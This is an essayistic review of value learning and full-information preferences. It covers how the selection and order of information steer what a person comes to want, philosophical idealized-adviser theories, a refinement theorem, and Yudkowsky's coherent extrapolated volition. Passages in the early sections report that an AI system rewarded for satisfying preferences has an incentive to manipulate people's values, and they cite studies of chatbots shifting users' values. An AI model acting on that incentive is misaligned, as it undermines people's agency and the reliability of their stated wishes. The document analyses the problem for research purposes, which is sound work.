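# Preferences under full information: who steers what a person learns, and whether value learning can avoid it

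## Full-information preferences and why the route to them matters

In value learning, an artificial intelligence (AI) system infers what people value from evidence such as their answers, choices and corrections, instead of pursuing a goal its designers wrote in advance. Researchers turned to this approach because good goals are hard to write. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a very capable machine told to cure cancer. Nothing in that instruction rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on, and a designer who added prohibitions one by one would have to anticipate every harmful method.

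A machine can learn what matters in several ways. In inverse reinforcement learning, it observes a person's actions and infers the rewards that would make those actions sensible. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes an assistance game as one in which the machine starts out unsure what the person wants and interacts with them to reduce that uncertainty. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, fits a reward model to people's stated preferences between outputs and then trains the chatbot to score well on that model.

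Each of these methods treats what people do or say as evidence of what they want, but people make mistakes. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains tuna. His behaviour is the same either way. An AI that already has evidence that Ben hates anchovies has good reason to suspect a mistake. Few people would want a shopping assistant to keep ordering him anchovies after it had detected the mistake.

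Cases like Ben's give designers a reason to look beyond what people now say or do. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel considers several things an AI could be aligned with. Instructions, taken literally, go wrong the way King Midas's wish did. Intentions can be misinformed. Preferences inferred from behaviour can harm the person who holds them, can include malice towards others, and adapt to hardship, so that someone with few opportunities comes to want little. The next candidate is what the person would want if rational and informed. Gabriel sees a drawback, which is that the designer now corrects people's preferences instead of taking them as they are. Somebody then has to decide what to correct. The correction also doesn't remove bad ends, since a well-informed person who reasons well can still want to hurt someone.

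Full-information preferences are the preferences a person would hold if they knew and understood all the relevant facts. The idea is older than AI, and some moral philosophers have based theories of a person's good on it. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three standards. Actual preferences are those people happen to have. Informed preferences are those they can form from accurate information and considered judgement. Ideal preferences are those they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Full-information preferences belong with the ideal kind, but Fumagalli defends only the informed kind. The difference hardly matters for Ben, because one fact about one can settles his question. It matters a good deal for someone deciding whether to have a child or change religion, because nobody could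 take in all the relevant facts, and it is far from obvious which facts are relevant.

A designer can try to find these preferences by elicitation or extrapolation. Elicitation means obtaining a person's preferences by asking, informing or observing them. Extrapolation means working out what they would prefer after learning or reflection that has not taken place; Soares gives the instruction as "do what I would want, if I had more knowledge and time to think". Either way, somebody gives information to the person or to a model of the person, and has to choose the facts, their order, their wording and when to stop. Steering means making those choices in a way that changes the recorded preference, whether or not anyone intends it.

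### Selection, order and incentive

The simplest way to steer someone is to show them some of the facts and not others. Suppose Ben's assistant tells him that tuna contains mercury and leaves out that it is a good source of protein, or does the reverse. Both statements are true, but which one he hears may well change what he buys for lunch. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), on AI-assisted decisions, recommends that an advising system disclose which outcome it is advocating, whose objective that outcome serves and how the user's personal information changed the case. It recommends this because a case can be slanted even when every argument in it is factually defensible. A rational listener can sometimes correct for what is missing, but only if they know the provider's motives.

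A system can select which questions people consider without anyone intending to mislead them. Soares describes one that asks its programmers questions in a foolish order. It spends a week on wind patterns and a second week on differences in elevation, and asks whether human-shaped things need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest and stopped answering.

Even if nobody stops early and the person hears everything, their final preferences may still depend on the order or manner in which they learned the information. This property is called path-dependence. It is harder to complain about than selection because the provider withheld nothing, and an auditor who compared the facts with the disclosures would find no gap.

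The third problem is the provider's incentive. A salesman who earns a commission on tuna has a reason to select and arrange facts in its favour, and an AI system can acquire a similar reason from its own objective. Soares points out that if a system is scored on fulfilling its operator's preferences, and some of its actions can affect the operator, then actions that make those preferences easier to fulfil will score highly. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, traces the problem to a conflict between learning future values and following current ones, which gives an agent a motive to manipulate the learning. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the concern to existing training methods, which model a person's preferences as static even though they change, and so may reward undue influence. *Constructive Alignment*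 (2026) argues that measuring whether preferences are satisfied cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gains compliance by shaping what they want.

Even a provider with no stake in the answer must choose what to present and in what order. Soares doubts that designers could simply forbid a system to affect its operator, since any question it asks will affect the operator in some way. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) offers some experimental support. In that study, talking with a language model for at most ten minutes moved people's reported value priorities towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) relative to a control condition without interaction, although the conversation had no persuasive aim and mentioned no particular values. These effects are about as large as those of experiments designed to change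 values. The shift faded quickly, and the design cannot separate the effect of the conversation from that of the extra time and reflection it gave people. Still, answers recorded at the end of the conversation would probably have differed from answers recorded a while later.

### An illustration of order

The following example uses invented numbers and makes no claim about how people actually respond. A woman is deciding whether her elderly father should stay in his own house or move to a care home. She gives weight *w* to his independence and 1 − *w* to his safety, and *w* starts at 0.5. He stays if *w* ends above 0.5 and moves if it ends below.

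She hears two testimonies, and their order determines whether the father moves. Testimony A comes from a man who flourished at home into his nineties, and it moves her weight *w* halfway from its current value to 1. Testimony B comes from a daughter whose mother lay on the kitchen floor for two days after a fall, and it moves *w* halfway to 0. If she hears A first, *w* rises to 0.75 and B then halves it to 0.375, so the father moves. If she hears B first, *w* drops to 0.25 and A then raises it to 0.625, so he stays.

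Her starting weight makes no difference to the decision. Hearing A then B takes any weight *w* to *w*/4 + 1/4, which is below 0.5 for every start short of 1. Hearing B then A takes it to *w*/4 + 1/2, which is above 0.5 for every start greater than 0. So the person who arranged the meetings determined her decision. Hearing both witnesses again does not help. If the testimonies keep alternating, her weight ends up moving between about 0.67 after each A and about 0.33 after each B, and the decision depends on when she stops listening.

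Order can matter even when each testimony moves her only slightly, if somebody groups the testimonies by kind. Half the distance is admittedly a very large step for one conversation. If each testimony closes only a fraction *k* of the distance, the results of the two orders differ by *k*², which is just 0.01 when *k* is a tenth. But twenty testimonies of each kind, each closing a tenth of the distance, leave her at about 0.11 if all the A's come first and at about 0.89 if all the B's do. Strict alternation would have kept her close to the middle.

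For comparison, she could approach a question of fact, such as whether her father has a particular heart condition, by Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs on evidence. She would multiply the odds on the hypothesis by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If she starts at even odds (1 to 1) and gets one test result with a likelihood ratio of 3 and another with a ratio of 1/3, she ends at even odds in either order, because 1 × 3 × 1/3 = 1 × 1/3 × 3 = 1.

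| | Start | After first item | After second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on independence, A then B | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Weight on independence, B then A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Probability of the condition, ratio 3 then 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the condition, ratio 1/3 then 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

After one item the figures for weight and probability agree exactly, and an observer who saw only that step could not say whether she had learned something or had come to care about something else. They part at the second item. Bayes' rule keeps a running tally from which nothing drops out, whereas each testimony in the example wipes out half of whatever was there before. (If the second test result depends on the first, its ratio has to take the first into account, and the total still comes out the same.)

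De Font-Reaulx's account of value shows where this difference sits. There, the value a person puts on an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference they expect it to make to other things they value:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here *r(o)* is the intrinsic part, and the Impact terms depend on the person's beliefs about what leads to what. Ben valued the can because he thought it would lead to tuna. When he reads the label, the Impact term drops, but he likes tuna as much as before. As long as the intrinsic parts stay fixed and the beliefs follow Bayes' rule, the final values depend on the total evidence and not on the order in which it arrives. The two testimonies, by contrast, changed how much the woman cared about independence and safety in themselves, so her final values may depend on which testimony she heard first.

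Correcting beliefs, then, need not be path-dependent, while changing what one cares about may be. But real people misjudge evidence, and order can affect their beliefs too. A rule for value change could also be insensitive to order if, for example, each testimony added a fixed amount to a running score. Which rule people follow is an empirical question. Order-independence also doesn't protect against selective evidence. A Bayesian who sees only the first test result, and doesn't suspect there was another, stops at 0.75.

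### Becoming better informed and genuine value change

The literature on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, draws a contrast similar to the one in the illustration. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call informed preferences a partial solution to the problem that preferences change. The solution works when the change comes from learning. A person may discover what they liked all along, correct a belief about the world, or think harder about what they value, and in each case an AI system could in principle aim at the preferences they end up with. The solution does not work for what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call genuine value change, which can come from drift, a deliberate choice such as taking up a new way of life, personal transformation, or adaptation to an oppressive or addictive environment. In these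 cases, they argue, the later preferences are in no sense more informed or rational than the earlier ones.

The usual justification for deferring to a person's later, better-informed self fails if the information changes their values. As *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) recounts, decision theorists have shown that under broad conditions a rational agent should expect to do at least as well by gathering information before acting. But the classical result scores every outcome by one fixed set of values, so if the information changes those values, the result does not determine whether to use the old ones or the new ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider the obvious solutions and find none easy. Serving current preferences gives an AI system an incentive to change them. Averaging over a person's past, present and future selves requires weights that nobody knows how to set. Ruling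 out illegitimate changes requires a way to distinguish them from legitimate ones.

The line is hard to draw partly because a single event can both inform a person and change what she cares about. The woman learns something about the risk of falls from the daughter's story about the kitchen floor, and perhaps something about what such a fall is like, which may count as information too. The story may also frighten her into caring less about her father's independence, and we can't separate these effects by looking at the story alone.

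People who have had to write working rules have still separated correcting a user's facts from steering their values. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, deducts seven points from an assistant that says nothing about a user's factual error, and three from one that uses subtle tactics, such as unsolicited counterarguments, to steer a user away from a stated value. This distinction is sensible as long as the assistant can tell whether it is dealing with a factual error or a value.

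*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, has a rubric for telling a distortion of someone's values from legitimate development. The rubric requires that users later describe having been talked into a position, or reject it as foreign to them, and that they connect this to the AI. This cautious standard avoids blaming a chatbot for every change of heart, but it misses anyone whose values changed so thoroughly that they now endorse the result. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) gives some reason to think such people exist. Participants rated a persuasive chatbot and a neutral one as similarly likable and convincing, though the persuasive one had changed their moral judgements. Similar ratings are indirect evidence that participants were unaware of being influenced, but they suggest that asking people whether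 they felt pushed is a weak check.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would drop preferences as the target and have an AI system meet the ideal of a good assistant, which lets a person's values grow through acceptable kinds of exploration and reflection without manipulating the person. They largely leave it to society to decide which kinds are acceptable.

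## The fully informed adviser in moral philosophy

Moral philosophers have tried for well over a century to say what sort of reflection would justify putting a person's later preferences ahead of their present ones. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who let people fully acquainted with two options decide which was better, and to Henry Sidgwick, who linked the good to what a person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". Sobel's examples show why present desires are an inadequate guide to what is good for a person. A woman may be desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart because she doesn't know that they are badly matched. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may never have wanted any, even though they would love it.

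Theories in this family are subjective in that they hold that a thing is good for a person because the person would want it if informed. The informed desire makes the thing good, rather than just indicating that it was already good. Anyone who accepts this can no longer check a procedure in the usual way, by comparing its results with the right answer.

### Brandt's therapy and Railton's traveller

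In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time, and Brandt counts the desire as rational if it survives. Suppose a student wants to be a surgeon mainly because his parents are delighted whenever he mentions it. Every evening for a month, he pictures the hours, the blood and the paperwork. If he still wants to be a surgeon after that, Brandt would count his desire as rational. Brandt meant the process to be free of values, so whoever supplies the facts may not praise, blame or reward the student, or use their own prestige to influence him.

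These restrictions rule out some crude steering but don't settle which facts to present. Under Brandt's rule, a fact is relevant if thinking about it would affect what the person wants. So nobody can list the relevant facts for the student without already knowing how he would react to each one.

Peter Railton's 1986 version adds an adviser. Railton imagines Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels wretched and homesick and longs for a glass of milk, and Lonnie-Plus, the same man with complete and vivid knowledge of his own body, mind and surroundings, and no faults in his reasoning. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, which Lonnie can't tell from how he feels. He also knows that milk is hard to digest and would make Lonnie worse, and that plenty of clear fluids would soon put him right, though he would hardly enjoy drinking them. Lonnie-Plus would therefore want Lonnie to want clear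 fluids, and on Railton's account this is what it means for them to be in Lonnie's interest. Ordinary facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances explain why the adviser reacts as he does.

Railton has a good reason to ask what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie rather than what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself. Lonnie badly needs a doctor's opinion, but Lonnie-Plus doesn't, because he already knows everything the doctor could tell him. Lonnie-Plus might also like to spend the afternoon on a mathematical problem that Lonnie could not follow. If Lonnie's good were whatever Lonnie-Plus wanted for himself, it would be good for Lonnie to skip the doctor and work on the problem.

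The adviser's recommendations must also be able to engage the man he advises. In a passage quoted in *How to be a Subjectivist* (Sobel 2017), Railton calls it "intolerably alienated" to suppose that a person's good might fail to engage him in any way, even if he were rational and aware. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, draws a further limit from Railton's formula. The informed self cannot want the ordinary self to have a desire that it would be irrational for him to have. There has to be some particular way in which the ordinary self could rationally acquire the desire, so the adviser can recommend only what he could reliably convey. One sentence would probably be enough to convey a desire for clear fluids, but a change of religion might take years, and the adviser would have to decide what to tell Lonnie first.

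Lonnie is an easy case for the same reason as Ben and his anchovies. Lonnie already wanted to feel better, and the adviser corrects only his beliefs about how to do so. The objections to the theory come from cases where the information also changes the person's goal.

### Pictures, first kisses and crowded heads

J. David Velleman, in a 1988 article on Brandt's definition of "good", objected that a fact doesn't determine how it should be presented. It can be put into words, a picture or a diagram, and people react differently to each. The woman deciding about her father might learn his risk of a serious fall from a percentage, a bar on a chart beside the risks of a care home, or a photograph of a kitchen floor, all of which can be accurate. Brandt's demand for vividness seems to favour the photograph, but photographs of contented old men in their gardens can also be vivid, and vividness alone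 doesn't determine how many of each she should look at.

The adviser might do better to experience the possible lives themselves instead of relying on representations of them. Sobel (1994) considers this in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* and finds the whole approach unworkable. In the serial version, the informed self lives through each of a person's possible lives in turn and remembers them all, so the earlier lives distort her experience of the later ones. Sobel gives the example of first kisses. Someone who has already lived a dozen lives cannot find out what a first kiss would be like in the thirteenth. Changing the order doesn't help, because some life has to come thirteenth, and a life's position may well affect how it compares with the rest.

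In the amnesia version, the informed self forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. This preserves experiences that depend on being new, such as a first kiss. But he must still compare the lives while remembering all of them at once. Suppose he thought gambling was empty when he was a monk and later, as a gambler, thought monks were cowards. Each judgement made sense within the life in which he made it, and remembering both gives him no way to choose between them. He may also go mad, or find the one ordinary life he is supposed to advise on unbearably limited. Murphy (1999) quotes what is probably Sobel's deepest objection, that the limitations the theory idealizes away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". On this view, the monk was content partly because he had not tried other ways of living.

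Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from the common thought that we could evaluate our options well if we had enough information about them at once. She doubts this because what someone can appreciate in a life depends on their temperament and what they already care about. A person able to appreciate every possible life would therefore have to be very unlike the person who asked for advice, and it's unclear why the adviser should have authority over the person advised.

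Loeb (1995) argues that no single theory can accommodate both intuitions that make full information attractive. One is that a person's good is connected to what motivates that person. This could conflict with the wish for a better-informed judge, because each addition to the adviser's knowledge may improve his forecasts but also gives him another chance to stop caring about what Lonnie cares about.

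Some philosophers try to avoid making one person compare many lives from a single point of view. Sobel describes theories that take each life separately and measure how far it satisfies the desires held within it, weighted by their intensity. The monk's life and the gambler's each get a score, and nobody has to have experienced both. This removes the problem of the order in which one person experiences the lives. But path-dependence within each life remains, because the person's desires are still those that their upbringing, friends and reading happened to produce. These theories also assume that the intensity of the monk's desires and the gambler's can be measured on one scale.

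These objections apply to the ideal of knowing everything at once, not to telling the woman that her sweetheart is unsuitable or Lonnie that he needs water. Fumagalli's more modest standard of accurate information and considered judgement avoids most of them.

### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), raised a doubt that would remain even if all of these problems were solved. People usually improve a procedure because they want it to track something. A man replaces the battery in his watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would be no defect. Subjective theories hold that desires determine what is valuable in this way, so Enoch asks what reason these theories leave for correcting desires.

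Enoch does not think it is enough that informed desires give more plausible verdicts than actual ones, because philosophers can devise any number of procedures to fit the verdicts they already believe. He thinks people try to imagine an option fully before trusting their desire for it because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent truth to find. He makes an exception for philosophers who openly offer a revised notion of value in place of the ordinary one. Sobel points out that this exception is quite large, since many of the best-known defenders of informed desires wrote in that spirit.

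Sobel's main reply is that the procedure tracks what an option would really be like, including how it would feel. This is a matter of fact and involves no prior view about what is valuable. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart in a sense wants a marriage she has falsely imagined, rather than the marriage as it would be. Informed desires are more truly desires for their objects, so a subjectivist can prefer them without assuming an independent standard of the good.

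He compares this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester has the person cleanse their palate between flavours, makes sure they are equally hungry each time, and changes the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first taste. The test can be double-blind, so that even its designer can't bias it towards a favourite. Each of these precautions can be justified without a view about which flavour ought to win.

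This is a good answer to Enoch, and it gives designers of such procedures a usable rule: a step is justified if it makes the person's picture of the options more accurate. But the ice cream test works because the toothpaste wears off and a spoonful of vanilla barely changes the taster. A marriage changes a person, so nobody can try a second one from the same starting point as the first. Sobel accepts that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't deliver the perfect forecast, and he cites his own first kisses as a serious difficulty. The rule also doesn't help when two accurate pictures of the same option produce different desires.

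### A novel that makes egoists

Philosophers who find informed-desire theories attractive have raised a related worry, that there is no earlier record of a person's values to show whether the procedure has preserved or replaced them. Human values are an untidy mixture of habits, feelings, principles and half-formed plans, which the procedure is supposed to turn into something definite. By contrast, a programmer might write a goal into one place in a robot that makes paperclips. Anyone could then give the robot more knowledge and intelligence, check that the goal was still there, and trust the result. But if a person's values were recorded like this in one place in the brain, nobody would need an informed adviser, because they could read the values directly.

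Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic, but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She now thinks of this as brainwashing. If becoming fully informed means reading everything, she has to read the novel, and afterwards she will say that it opened her eyes. She can predict this change, but she can't determine from the prediction which description is correct, and no further fact about the novel seems to settle the question.

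A bliss-inducing experience machine raises the same difficulty, though it changes people's minds without words. People who spend time in it regularly come to believe that nothing in life is better, because it sends strong reward signals to the brain. Travel, good food and romance change people's minds by the same general mechanism, only less strongly. Someone who now cares about many things besides pleasure might conclude either that the machine would addict him or that he doesn't know how good these experiences are.

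Screening out influences that would have worked whatever their content would exclude a speaker who could talk an audience into anything, and such a speaker is a poor guide to what the audience values. But it would also exclude the influence of a hometown, since people become attached to whichever town they grew up in, and few would call that brainwashing. The screen would still allow the novel, which affects readers through what it says.

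So something has to determine which influences belong in the procedure, and there are few possible sources. One is the procedure itself, considered apart from anyone's attitudes. Full information is the natural candidate, because a person who has it cannot make mistakes about means and has nothing left to learn that might change their mind. Yet the fully informed being may be so far from human that its wishes have no obvious authority over the person it started from, just as a vastly enlarged ant's wishes would have no obvious authority over the original ant. Path-dependence may also produce many such beings who disagree with one another. And if no fact that people now know settles what they should want for its own sake, it's hard to see why knowing all the facts would. A fully informed person torn between loyalty and honesty would still have to decide between them. Adding empathy, vivid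 imagination or a cool head might settle the conflict, but choosing those traits over others is already a value judgement.

Another option is to choose the procedure according to the person's actual attitudes. Coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's design for acting on people's reflective wishes, does this in part. This respects the person, but people are as conflicted about how to reflect as about anything else, and the method they favour may depend on the weather or on what they have read lately. It also gives some desires priority without justification. Suppose Harriet has a spiteful wish that a colleague will fail, and wishes she didn't have it. Most of us side with the second wish, but both are desires, and it takes an argument to show that a desire about another desire should take priority. A person can also be wrong about methods. Someone might choose one that locks in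 their current opinions before they have learned anything, and this couldn't be a mistake if their actual attitudes determine which method is right.

The remaining option is to appeal to the method that a person would choose after idealization. This is circular until someone specifies the idealization, like choosing a voting system by using the best voting system. One might try to break the circle by requiring that the procedure be self-ratifying. If *P*(*s*) denotes the values that a person *s* has after going through a procedure *P*, then *P* is self-ratifying if someone with the values *P*(*s*) would endorse having gone through *P*.

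This requirement is far too easy to meet. If the procedure includes the egoist novel, the woman becomes an egoist and is glad she read it, because she thinks she would otherwise have wasted her life on other people. If the procedure leaves the novel out, she remains an altruist and is equally glad, because she thinks the book would have corrupted her. Both procedures meet the requirement, and so would one that rewired her brain to make her care only about paperclips, since she would then see that she might have made far fewer without it. A person who holds a set of values has a reason to welcome whatever caused them to pursue those values, so they will endorse nearly any thorough change of values once it has happened.

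If a procedure fails the test by leaving people wishing they had never undergone it, that is evidence against it. But passing the test is only weak evidence in its favor. The same limitation applies to the rubric based on whether chatbot users later disown their new opinions.

Adding more checks doesn't obviously help either. We could require ten copies of the woman to consider every step for a thousand years, with another ten copies to approve each conclusion. Someone could always propose a hundred copies, or one more layer of approval, and wherever the checking stops, the last step is unchecked. This matters for a theory on which the output of the ideal process is what makes things good, though it would not matter much if we only wanted a method better than snap judgement.

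### Convergence, tolerance and choosing a self

Defenders of idealization can reply that people who learned everything might end up with roughly the same preferences whatever order they learned it in, so nobody would have to choose an order. This could be true, but it is a guess about minds that nobody has observed, and the altruist who knows what the novel would do to her has some evidence against it in her own case.

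A person with hardly any settled values seems to lose nothing by deferring to the procedures in the hope that they converge. If they do, she gains the answer, and if they don't, no answer was better than another. But someone who already has firm convictions can lose them to a process whose outcome is more or less an accident. She may do better with a cautious kind of reflection that fills in the gaps and leaves her convictions alone.

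A more modest reply is to tolerate some indeterminacy, as we do when we call people bald without being able to say exactly how many hairs it takes not to be. A person's possible informed selves may disagree about a great deal and still all agree that she shouldn't torture cats or devote her life to eating bricks. Where they agree, she has good reason to listen, and even where they don't, she may think any of them a better judge than she is now. This settles more questions than one might expect, and leaving some open is no reason to reject informed advice. But it doesn't help with the elderly father if half of the informed selves would move him and half would not, because the decision then falls to whoever determines which of them gets consulted.

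If a person's informed selves disagree, they could vote. Suppose a woman cares strongly about the environment, and also about her health, her friends and having an interesting life. Her informed selves might include marine biologists, climate scientists, investors in green technology and violent saboteurs. A ranked ballot would probably favour the moderate careers, though voting rules can produce ties and awkward results. The larger drawback is that she may reasonably not care who won, because the selves in the majority could favour the same career for incompatible reasons.

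It might be better to let her choose. On a recent version of this view, the actual woman, with all her limitations, picks one of her informed selves, as she might pick a trustee, and gives it authority over what she has reason to do. Every candidate is already informed and coherent, so she cannot pick one that rests on a factual mistake, even though her own ignorance made idealization necessary. The proposal also fits how people think when they turn down a job because of the person it would make them.

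An existentialist would go further and say that even if all of a person's informed selves agree, the person still has a choice. A man who discovers that all his informed selves are villains has learned a fact about himself, and he is free to decline their advice. On this view, people partly make their own values, and they have choices to make at every stage, not only once they know all the facts.

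Both proposals are attractive because neither treats the person as merely looking up an answer. But both assume that the actual person's choice is reasonably stable. The trustee view works only if she has a determinate response to the candidates, since otherwise the original problem recurs in her choice among them. She may not have one, because she has never met these people and someone has to introduce them. If she hears about the saboteur first, described as a woman of rare courage, she may choose differently than if she hears about her last, after three pleasant scientists. Giving the actual self the final say helps protect her from an adviser who has stopped caring about her, but it does little to limit the influence of whoever introduces the candidates.

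### A theorem about refining one's values

*Learning the Value of Value Learning*, by Alex John London and Aydin Mohseni, proves a more optimistic result, that refining one's values before acting is beneficial on average. In its example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and at first see only two options, splitting it or fighting over it. After some thought, the arborist realizes that he wants the seeds and the baker that she wants the rind. They still care about the same things, but they now distinguish between ways of dividing the orange that they had previously lumped together, and one of those ways suits them both.

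The theorem itself concerns a single person and an act *A* that is at least as good as any other open to her. She refines it by distinguishing two ways of doing it, which turn out to have values *u*₁ and *u*₂. Write *q* for the probability that *A*, if she did it without choosing between them, would take the first form. The main assumption is a reflection condition, which requires that her present value for *A* equal the average value she expects to give it after thinking:

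$$U_0(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[q u_1 + (1-q)u_2\right]$$

She must also think it possible that *u*₁ and *u*₂ differ, and neither form can have zero probability. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(u_1, u_2)\right] > U_0(A)$$

The proof uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and is strictly greater when they differ and both weights are positive. Before refining, she had to accept the average of the two forms, but now she can pick the better one. For example, she might value *A* at 6 and consider its two forms equally probable. If she expects, with even chances, to find either that both forms are worth 6 or that one is worth 9 and the other 3, then the best form has an expected value of 7.5. In practice thinking takes time, so London and Mohseni add that she should continue only while the next refinement is worth more than the time it takes.

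The model covers people who specify more precisely what they already endorse. It excludes, by stipulation, experiences that change what someone values. The reflection condition rules out some of these changes. The altruist who knows about the egoist novel violates the condition because she values giving to charity more highly than she expects to after reading it. The theorem therefore gives her no reason to open the book.

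However, the condition rules out only shifts that the person expects on average, and values can satisfy it while still depending on the route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman values keeping her father at home at 6 and the care home at 5. There are three equally probable ways of keeping him at home: an emergency alarm, a visiting nurse or a live-in carer. Whichever of these she considers first, on its own, disappoints her. If she starts with the alarm, she values it at 3 and the other two, still considered as one option, at 7.5. When she then considers those two separately, she values the nurse at 6 and the carer at 9. If she starts with the carer instead, she ends up valuing the carer at 3, the nurse at 6 and the alarm at 9.

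| | Alarm | Nurse | Carer | Average | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the alarm first | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 | Carer |
| Considers the carer first | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 | Alarm |

The reflection condition holds at every step on both routes. One third of 3 plus two thirds of 7.5 is 6, and the average of 6 and 9 is 7.5. She refines her best option each time, as the theorem requires, and her best available value rises from 6 to 7.5 to 9. She has drawn the same distinctions on both routes, but they end in opposite decisions.

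London and Mohseni describe an ideal agent who has already valued every possible distinction. If each refinement uncovered another part of that agent's single, complete set of values, the order of the refinements could not matter. But this assumes that the person in question has such a set, which the objections to full information put in doubt, and the proof never uses that assumption. London and Mohseni also show that anyone can build a division into many options from two-way divisions. A person can therefore reach the full list of options step by step, but this result does not restrict the values she attaches to them along the way.

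The reflection condition also constrains only the woman's expectations. A care adviser who knows that she is always disappointed by whichever arrangement she hears about first can control her choice through the order in which he mentions them. She will still be right, by the values she ends up with, that thinking it over was worthwhile.

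## Two designs for computing a person's reflection

Philosophers can describe a fully informed adviser without deciding what he read first or when he stopped reading, but a programmer who wants a machine to consult such an adviser has to decide both. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a program that would predict what humanity would want after learning more and growing up further, and then act on the prediction. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defined an AI's goal as whatever one simulated person would settle on after reflecting for a very long time. Neither design gives the real person new information, so nobody can steer her by talking to her. But someone still has to choose which facts the simulation includes, in what order, and when it stops.

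### What the program predicts

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls A Fred's decision and B his "volition", because Fred would have asked for B had he known where the diamond was. This is the same correction as telling Ben about the anchovies. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what he would want the code of a very powerful AI to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and different possible future Freds would probably write different programs.

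The program starts with a detailed model of Fred's mind, perhaps a complete readout of his brain, and adds any other information it has. Its output is meant to approximate what would happen if someone gave Fred new knowledge, had him think for a year, or let his opinions develop over fifty years. Four phrases describe the changes it should simulate.

"Knew more" corrects mistakes of fact, such as Fred's about the diamond. "Thought faster" covers better reasoning from the same facts. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear after another week's thought. Fred wanted the diamond and this person wanted the banana all along, so these two changes need not make the result depend on the order in which the person learns things.

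The other two phrases can change the goal itself. In the example for "were more the people we wished we were", Fred has decided to murder Steve and claims that Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. The program simulates Fred with less hatred, predicts that this Fred would be horrified at his earlier plan, and leaves the murder out. If the program had weakened Fred's scruples instead, it might well have found a Fred who was content with the murder. To avoid this, Yudkowsky says the program should first work out which of his desires Fred wants it to count, and only then extrapolate. For "had grown up farther together", the program simulates people influencing one another, because nobody develops their opinions in isolation.

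A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes the simulated people as knowing everything the AI knows and considering all the arguments. If the program could do this, nobody could steer it by leaving an argument out, but the simulated people would still have to consider the arguments in some order.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposes three measures, which he calls ad hoc, for results that are uncertain or hard to interpret. Spread measures how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. If the program can only predict a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas has spread. Muddle measures self-contradiction, as when you would reject a banana if you got one and complain if you didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to your present self. At a short distance, you would readily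 agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, you would need a long education before it seemed obvious in retrospect, and at a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

Spread is the quantity that can show path-dependence. Suppose the woman deciding about her elderly father hears dozens of testimonies for and against keeping him at home, each as powerful as the original two, so that she always follows the last one she hears. If a program simulated her hearing equal numbers of both kinds in random order, she would move her father in half the runs and keep him at home in the rest, which is the maximum spread for a yes-or-no question.

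In such a case the program should leave the options open and wait for people to decide. If the overall disorder is too great, it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way instead of guessing. This is a better response to disagreement among a person's informed selves than most in the philosophical literature, because it doesn't require anyone to choose among them. The program can still act where the runs agree, for instance by making sure that her father can call for help if he falls.

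But waiting favors one of the two outcomes in dispute, because the father stays at home while the program waits. If he falls in the meantime, or the care home gives his room to someone else, the delay will have settled the question.

In the essay's design, a predicted wish can also prevent something more easily than it can bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% probability that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. This is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. The design also considers how strong and clear a preference is, as well as how many people hold it, so a mild and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%.

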